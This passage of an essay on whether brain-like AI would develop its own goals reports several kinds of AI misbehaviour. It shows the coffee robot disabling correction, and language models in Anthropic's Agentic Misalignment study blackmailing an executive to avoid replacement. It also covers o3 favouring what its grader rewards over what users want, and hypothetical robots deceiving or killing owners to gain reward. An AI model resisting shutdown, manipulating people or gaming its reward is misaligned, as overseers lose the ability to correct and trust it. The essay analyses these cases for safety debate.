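The alternative is a barrier that even a highly intelligent machine could not break. Byrnes mentions a proposal by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter and colleagues to keep a machine inside several stages of airtight boxes, with laser interlocks and Faraday cages to block radio signals. Byrnes thought it could work. But Hawkins wants machines that explore the internet and build on Mars, and it is hard to see how they could do that from inside such a box.

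### The coffee robot, with numbers

Russell's best-known example is a robot sent to fetch coffee. In 2019 he defended it on Facebook against LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador, in an exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a simple mathematical model in which the robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best policy for getting coffee includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the human will interfere.

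Byrnes's review has a milder version, in which the robot predicts that its owner is about to say "fetch the tea instead." Its Judge still scores plans by whether the coffee arrives, so it rejects a plan to listen and approves one to switch off the microphone.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that delivering the coffee scores 1, the chance that the owner will change the order to another drink is 0.3, and switching off the microphone lowers the score by 0.05 because it takes time and effort. A robot that listens will deliver the coffee only if the order doesn't change, so its expected score is 0.7. A robot that switches off its microphone will always deliver the coffee and score 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. If the goal is instead to carry out the owner's latest request, a robot that listens always brings the right drink and scores 1, while one that doesn't listen brings the wrong drink three times in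 ten and has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65.

| Goal | Robot listens | Robot switches off its microphone |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the coffee | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Carry out the latest request | 1 | 0.65 |

With the coffee goal, the robot stops listening whenever the chance of a countermand is greater than the loss in score from avoiding it. Pressing Russell's button involves no loss, so any chance at all is enough. Zador objected that a robot would lose a lot by attacking people to get coffee, because they might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. He has a point, since if interfering lowered the robot's score by 0.4 instead of 0.05, it would score only 0.6 and would do better to listen. But the loss depends on the robot's abilities, and a more capable robot will find ways to interfere that lower its score less.

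LeCun preferred to change the goal. He thought people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and compared it to building cars without brakes. The lower row of the table supports him, since a robot with the goal shown there has no reason to avoid correction. The dispute is then about whether engineers can reliably give a robot that goal.

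A small mistake in the robot's goal could matter. Suppose the robot learns to carry out the latest request *that it has heard*, and delivering tea scores only 0.8 because tea is more trouble to make. Listening now scores 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, and switching off the microphone scores 0.95, so the robot switches it off again, although its goal sounds almost the same. Other mistakes do less harm. A robot that gave equal weight to the two goals in the table would still listen, because listening would score 0.85 and not listening 0.8, so in this example the right goal does not have to be the only one.

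### Can people install the right goal?

LeCun's best evidence was that people already correct badly chosen objectives. Parents do it by teaching children and governments by passing laws, and he argued that machines should be easier to correct because engineers can change their objectives directly. He said Facebook had stopped maximising clicks when it saw the side effects. Russell replied that this proved his own point, since capable people there had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions. Both are right about the case, because Facebook chose badly and then corrected its choice. However, its software did nothing to prevent the correction.

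Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, thought it reasonable to expect a solution but was not certain of one. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success, while Russell was not when the stakes were existential. The alignment researcher Alex Turner criticised the debate in his *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, writing that the participants should have discussed how probable it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that a machine learns to seek it. Russell's model proves that power-seeking can arise, but no toy example can show how often it will. LeCun had argued that power-seeking would be weak, because subgoals drive behaviour much less strongly than built-in objectives.

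Members of Numenta's forum raised more practical objections when Byrnes posted his review there, in a thread called *My "Thousand Brains" book review* (2021). One member thought that a runaway company boss would face equally powerful machines at the FBI and the Defense Department. Byrnes asked him what code he would put in the Judge of the FBI's machine. The member first suggested rewarding the machine for every rogue AI it caught, then conceded that this had the same sort of flaw as the share price. He preferred a mixture of measures, as in animals, so the company boss might, for instance, lose points for every lawsuit. A mixture would be harder to cheat than one number, though a machine could avoid lawsuits by hiding what it had done.

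Another member said that a proper Judge would learn along with the neocortex. A robot that ignored its owner would have a bad experience and learn not to do it again. Byrnes thought this was "not crazy" and imagined giving the owner a remote control with a "good" button and a "bad" one. The trouble is that the same training could teach the robot to like different things:

- If it likes the owner's approval, it may deceive the owner when it expects to get away with it.
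- If it likes the owner pressing the button, it may force the owner to press it.
- If it just likes the button being pressed, it may kill the owner and press it itself.

While the robot is weak, all three motives would produce the same good behaviour, so the owner could not tell by watching which one it had. Byrnes thought the buttons were promising only if researchers learned to look inside the machine and reward it for doing the right thing for the right reason.

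Later in the same thread, a member proposed that people replace the Judge, perhaps as a board to limit the damage from any one person's bad judgment. This would keep the motives human. But he expected that people would be too slow to score every thought and would need a database of patterns marked good and bad to score thoughts while they slept. Such a database is much like the memorised list in Byrnes's Judge, and its scores could drift in the same way, although he wanted people to be able to rewrite them at will.

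Hawkins also posted in the thread, but only to tell a disappointed reader why the last part of the book mattered. Byrnes replied that, despite their disagreements, he was delighted that Hawkins treated the consequences of success as part of his work.

The forum discussion left the two sides closer than their conclusions suggest. When a member described a robot that gets its reward for pleasing its owner, Byrnes agreed that "do whatever my owner wants me to do" was a good goal, and possibly a completely safe one, but said he did not know how to give a robot that goal. In his review, he called the problem wide open and said it was not certain that things would go wrong. This is enough to undermine Hawkins's confidence that "We will not lose control", but it does not show how likely a disaster is.

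Byrnes has since become much more pessimistic. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), he argued that brain-like superintelligence would be ruthless unless someone invented a way to prevent it, but he wrote in a later comment that none of his three main arguments for this was an "airtight proof".

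## Attempts to build intelligence without goals, and the evidence from AI agents, 2023 to 2026

Hawkins's comparison of the neocortex to a map does not prove that a neocortex cut off from the rest of the brain would have no goals. A fuller argument comes from affective neuroscience, the study of emotions in the brain. If emotions originate outside the neocortex, and the neocortex needs them to create goals, then an isolated neocortex would not create any.

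The first premise has good support. Researchers have repeatedly produced seven basic emotions in mammals, including fear, rage and a general urge to seek, by stimulating the brain directly. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp traced these emotions to circuits below the neocortex. People also learn complex emotions such as shame, but they build these from the basic ones.

The evidence for the second premise is less direct. Antonio Damasio, another neuroscientist, studied patients whose emotions had faded after brain damage. They could still reason and solve problems, but they made disastrous decisions and often could not decide at all. A thought experiment also supports the premise. Someone who puts on a virtual reality headset to enjoy a roller coaster may start to feel sick, and the nausea gives her a new goal of stopping.

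The roller coaster example shows that a feeling can create a goal, but something else might also create one. Damasio's best-known patients suggest that a mind can reason well and still be nearly helpless without something to weigh its options, which an engineer would have to supply in an AI. These patients had damage to the prefrontal cortex, which is part of the neocortex, so they do not show how an intact neocortex would behave alone.

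### Tools that only answer questions

The argument leads to a proposal for tool AI, meaning a system that answers questions or makes predictions but pursues no aims of its own. The tool would have an artificial neocortex and two permanent goals, to learn about the world and to answer its users' questions. Mechanisms outside the neocortex would handle these goals. One would direct the tool's curiosity by detecting novelty, another would drop tasks on which its predictions had stopped improving, and a timer would end the search for an answer. To choose between options, the tool would ask its users, whose emotions would stand in for the old brain it lacks. Experts would train each tool for years in one field, such as medicine or law, and would check its answers before anyone acted on them.

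Such a tool is supposed to have no wish to survive because its neocortex would set no subgoals. It would move through its model one location at a time and find each step only when it reached the previous one, so staying switched on could never become a lasting aim. Even on this account, a tool might pick up unwanted goals from its teachers, and testing might miss some of them. The proposed remedy is to keep testing tools after release, with malicious questions and corrupted data. This is sensible, but it means dropping the claim that a machine will have only the goals its designers chose.

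Byrnes was very keen on a similar idea for a month or two, a model that learns only by predicting. In a comment under his 2021 review, he explained why he had lost enthusiasm for it. Predictive accuracy can separate true ideas from false ones, because a model that keeps forecasting rain on dry days will lose influence. But it cannot sort ideas that make themselves true. "I will move my arm" and "I will keep my arm still" would each prove accurate if acted on, so something other than accuracy has to choose between them.

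Byrnes thinks the same applies to choosing what to think about. An easy question may not require a choice, because the answer comes to mind. A hard one requires a thinker to break the problem down, try several approaches and drop the ones that fail. He believes people learn to do this because some thoughts are more rewarding than others. He acknowledged that a machine might do this without rewards and did not want to discourage anyone from trying to build one.

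The proposed tool already partly answers this objection. Its mechanism for dropping unpromising tasks is a crude version of Byrnes's Judge, applied to thoughts instead of actions. It may be enough for some questions, but harder ones would probably need a better Judge, and the tool's designers would then face more of the problems Byrnes described.

Byrnes also doubted that people would be satisfied with tools when they could have robots. Hawkins himself is an example, since his plans for Mars rely on robots.

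Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different tool, "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. It would not copy the brain or learn by moving around. People could use it for research, or to estimate the chance that an AI agent's next action would cause harm and block the action if that chance was too high. Bengio shares Hawkins's hope for AI that understands without having goals, but he thinks engineers must work to achieve it, and he sees agents as the main danger.

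### What Monty does

Hawkins's own programme gives some idea of how much direction a brain-like model needs. In 2024 he set up the Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit directed by Viviane Clay. It released its software, Monty, for anyone to use. Monty's learning modules do the job of cortical columns. Sensor modules supply them with input, and a motor system moves the sensors.

Each learning module can also propose a goal-state, a target condition for the system to bring about. According to Clay and colleagues, the motor system can act on a goal-state directly, or other modules can break it into simpler ones. In a future kitchen robot, for example, one module might propose a full cup of coffee, and others might propose a hand on the pot and a tilted wrist.

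So far, Monty uses goal-states mainly to decide where to look. The first measurements of its performance come from Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*. Suppose Monty is examining an object that might be a mug or a soup can:

1. A learning module keeps a score for each hypothesis about what the object is, how it is turned and which part the sensor is on. Each observation raises or lowers the scores.
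2. The module takes the two leading candidates and lines up its models of them at the spot where it estimates the sensor to be.
3. For every point on the mug, it finds the distance to the nearest point on the can, then picks the point where this distance is greatest. If a point on the rim is 2 millimetres from the can and one on the handle is 40, it picks the handle.
4. It proposes a goal-state in which the sensor is looking at that point, and the motor system moves the sensor there. If there is no handle, the mug's score falls.

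When several modules propose goal-states at once, the motor system follows the one with the highest confidence.

These goal-states are subgoals, not drives. Monty looks for the handle because its programmers wrote a routine for telling objects apart, and it stops when one hypothesis is far enough ahead. No reward guides it, and nothing in the program makes it look for another mug afterwards. This supports Hawkins's view that a system can model the world without wanting anything. It also slightly weakens Byrnes's argument, since a fixed rule can direct a simple investigation without rewards.

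But a learning module does more than a map, because it also recommends where to go. The planning happens inside the part Hawkins calls inert, and only the final aim has to come from outside. If engineers gave a more capable version the aim of finishing a Mars habitat, the modules that modelled the world would propose the steps too, and these could include preventing interruption. Monty also conflicts with the idea that a neocortex-like tool would set no subgoals, because it specifies each goal-state before reaching it. Its goal-states are short-lived, however, and an aim would have to last to become anything like a wish to survive.

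### The results and the forecasts

Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on 77 household objects in a simulator, after showing it each object from 14 angles. They then made the task harder in stages.

| Test | Objects identified | Median error in orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar orientations | 98.6% | 0° |
| Sensor noise added | 95.1% | 3° |
| New orientations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new orientations | 88.1% | 6° |
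| The same, with every object coloured blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Monty learned quickly, identifying about half of the objects after a single view of each, while a standard image-recognition network trained from scratch identified about 30 percent. It could also learn the objects one after another with little forgetting, unlike a network pretrained on 14 million images. The goal-states helped only slightly. When Monty already had a simple routine for following an object's curves, adding them raised accuracy from 95.6 to 96.4 percent and cut the median number of steps from 30 to 28.

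These are good results for learning from little data, but the task was narrow. Monty sensed one object at a time, and during training the researchers supplied each object's identity and orientation. Leadholm and colleagues write that they had not yet addressed several problems, including moving objects, objects made of other objects, and actions that change the world. Hawkins's team has since extended the theory, and *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (2025) deals with how the brain might model objects made of other objects. At a question session in December 2025, listed in the Thousand Brains Project's *Meet Monty 2026* (2025), people were still asking how soon Monty would learn language and how the team would extend it to abstract thought and planning.

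Hawkins had expected to be much further along in reverse engineering the neocortex. In the 2014 report that Jurvetson quotes, he said, "We're going to finish this off in less than five years". By about 2019 his estimate was within 20 years, and in 2021 it was perhaps a few years. In 2025, on episode 281 of *The Jim Rutt Show*, he said he did not think of it as a 20-year project, because the foundations were in place. He recalled predicting early in his career that billions of people would own handheld computers, which sounded so outlandish that his head of marketing asked him to stop saying it.

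Hawkins was right about the computers, but his 2014 forecast was wrong. His later forecasts are harder to judge because finishing a theory of the neocortex, building useful software and matching human intelligence are different achievements. His forecasting record matters to the argument about risk because he has said he understands intelligent machines well enough to know what they will do. So far, he has been able to test that understanding only on a system that recognises cups and spoons and has no opportunity to resist its designers.

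### Who supplies the goals

Hawkins has not changed his view of the risk. In *'AI will not destroy humanity'*, a 2023 interview for the Chinese outlet Jiemian, Sima asked him whether AI threatened human survival. He said he saw no "direct existential risk", though he expected people to use AI for misinformation and war. On The Jim Rutt Show, he said that Bostrom had gone much too far in *Superintelligence*, but also that somebody would have to give the machine its goals and that people needed to be careful about how they did it. His point about goals is close to what Byrnes had been telling him, except that Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to be careful enough.

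Hawkins told Rutt that he was partly motivated by the hope that human knowledge could outlast human biology. He worries about the future of a species that is part animal. People who share his hope might disagree about what counts as losing humanity's future. If a civilisation of machines outlived us and preserved all our knowledge, much of what Hawkins values would survive, but humans would still be extinct.

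Clay also distinguishes between a model and its use. In *Is the Thousand Brains Project creating mechanisms akin to the prefrontal cortex?*, a thread on the project's forum, a scholar of religion asked whether the project's AI would lack the brain's capacity for ethics. Clay replied that this sounded like "asking whether a map has ethics." She said Monty might one day learn models of ethics and religion, but users would decide what to do with them.

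The answer relies heavily on the user, and the project has decided to let anybody use its technology. In *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*, Clay explains that the team did not expect a powerful technology to stay under the control of one well-meaning organisation. The team therefore published the code so that outsiders could find faults, develop defences and prevent a monopoly. A forum member called ash replied that people had said the same about earlier technologies, which had then helped criminals make deepfakes and ended artists' careers. Ash added that free software would not give ordinary people the factories and supply chains to build robots. Clay accepted the point about hardware and said that Monty was nowhere near replacing anyone's job, so there was still time to adapt.

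Openness makes it easier to study Monty while it is weak. But it also means that anyone with a computer could eventually be one of the designers Hawkins relies on to choose sensible goals, and the project could not recall a copy that someone had changed. Clay's other argument for safety is that people can easily see how Monty reaches its conclusions. That is true of the present version, which stores objects as explicit three-dimensional graphs, but Clay and colleagues say they may later replace such parts with "more powerful, albeit more inscrutable neural components."

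### Byrnes's revised case

Byrnes updated his online introduction to the safety of brain-like AI in January 2026. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* focuses on the reward function, the code that defines which outcomes a learning machine will find good or bad. Byrnes agrees with Hawkins that a machine without one would want nothing. If programmers set the reward to zero in MuZero, a program that learns to play games such as chess, it would make random moves forever and not "start fighting for justice."

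Byrnes draws a different lesson from this. In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of the same series, he separates human drives that a learner may need, such as curiosity, from those a programmer could leave out, such as kindness to friends. A programmer could also add a drive no animal has had, such as one to predict stock prices. The old brain that Hawkins wants to leave out also makes people care about one another, so a machine built without it would lack that motive unless somebody added it.

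In the revised series, Byrnes says instrumental convergence is not inevitable, because it arises when a machine has preferences about the future, especially the distant future. A machine could instead care only about how it acts now. He expects that such a machine would achieve little and that a less cautious company would soon overtake it with a machine that cared about results. People have both kinds of preference, and he thinks a brain-like machine might too, but nobody has worked out how to arrange this safely.

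He also warns against taking comfort from today's chatbots because they follow instructions sensibly. In his view, they get most of their abilities by imitating human text, while a brain-like machine would learn by pursuing rewards, so a chatbot's good behaviour is weak evidence of how such a machine would behave. For the same reason, a chatbot's bad behaviour is weak evidence too.

### Aims that nobody chose

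Hawkins's claim that machines acquire motives only by design can also be tested on other kinds of AI. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic placed language models from several companies in a fictional firm, with access to its email and a harmless business goal. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict over goals, the models almost never attempted blackmail.

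Nobody had told the models to protect themselves or threaten anyone. The result is also a problem for Hawkins's remarks on blackmail, which he discussed in connection with nuclear weapons and control of the internet. Here the models got their leverage from access to an inbox, which many companies would give an AI assistant.

It is less clear what can be inferred about the models' aims from their behaviour. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, and Anthropic said it had not seen such behaviour in real use. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 55 percent of the time when it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 percent when it stated that it was in a test. This makes it harder to dismiss the blackmail as a performance for the testers. But the models had learned from human writing, which contains many threats, betrayals and rebellious robots, and they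 may have been continuing a familiar story. Hawkins could say that the models had indirectly copied the human old brain by learning from what people wrote.

That reply works less well for motives that come from training with rewards. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied such motives in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader, the system that scores its work, would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it did. Later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader would reward.

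OpenAI wanted a model that was good at its tasks, but the training also strengthened a tendency to do whatever scored well. o3 may simply have learned to treat the grader's standard as the definition of the task, which would not require it to desire reward the way a hungry person desires food. Whether or not it has such a desire, it would serve its users worse whenever the grader's standard differed from what they wanted. This would be hard to notice in ordinary use, where the two mostly agree. Byrnes's owner with the "good" and "bad" buttons would have the same difficulty noticing it.

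Hawkins can object that none of these systems works like a neocortex. He told Sima that chatbots "only know the statistics of text" and cannot understand the world without moving and interacting with it. The contrast has weakened, because agents built on language models now browse websites, run programs and respond to what happens, and Hawkins himself counts following links as a kind of movement. They still do not learn the way his theory describes, so they cannot show what a machine made of artificial cortical columns would do. The o3 result is the more relevant of the two because it concerns training by reward, which a brain-like machine might also use. Leadholm and colleagues write that Monty could use reinforcement learning, but they leave it for future research.
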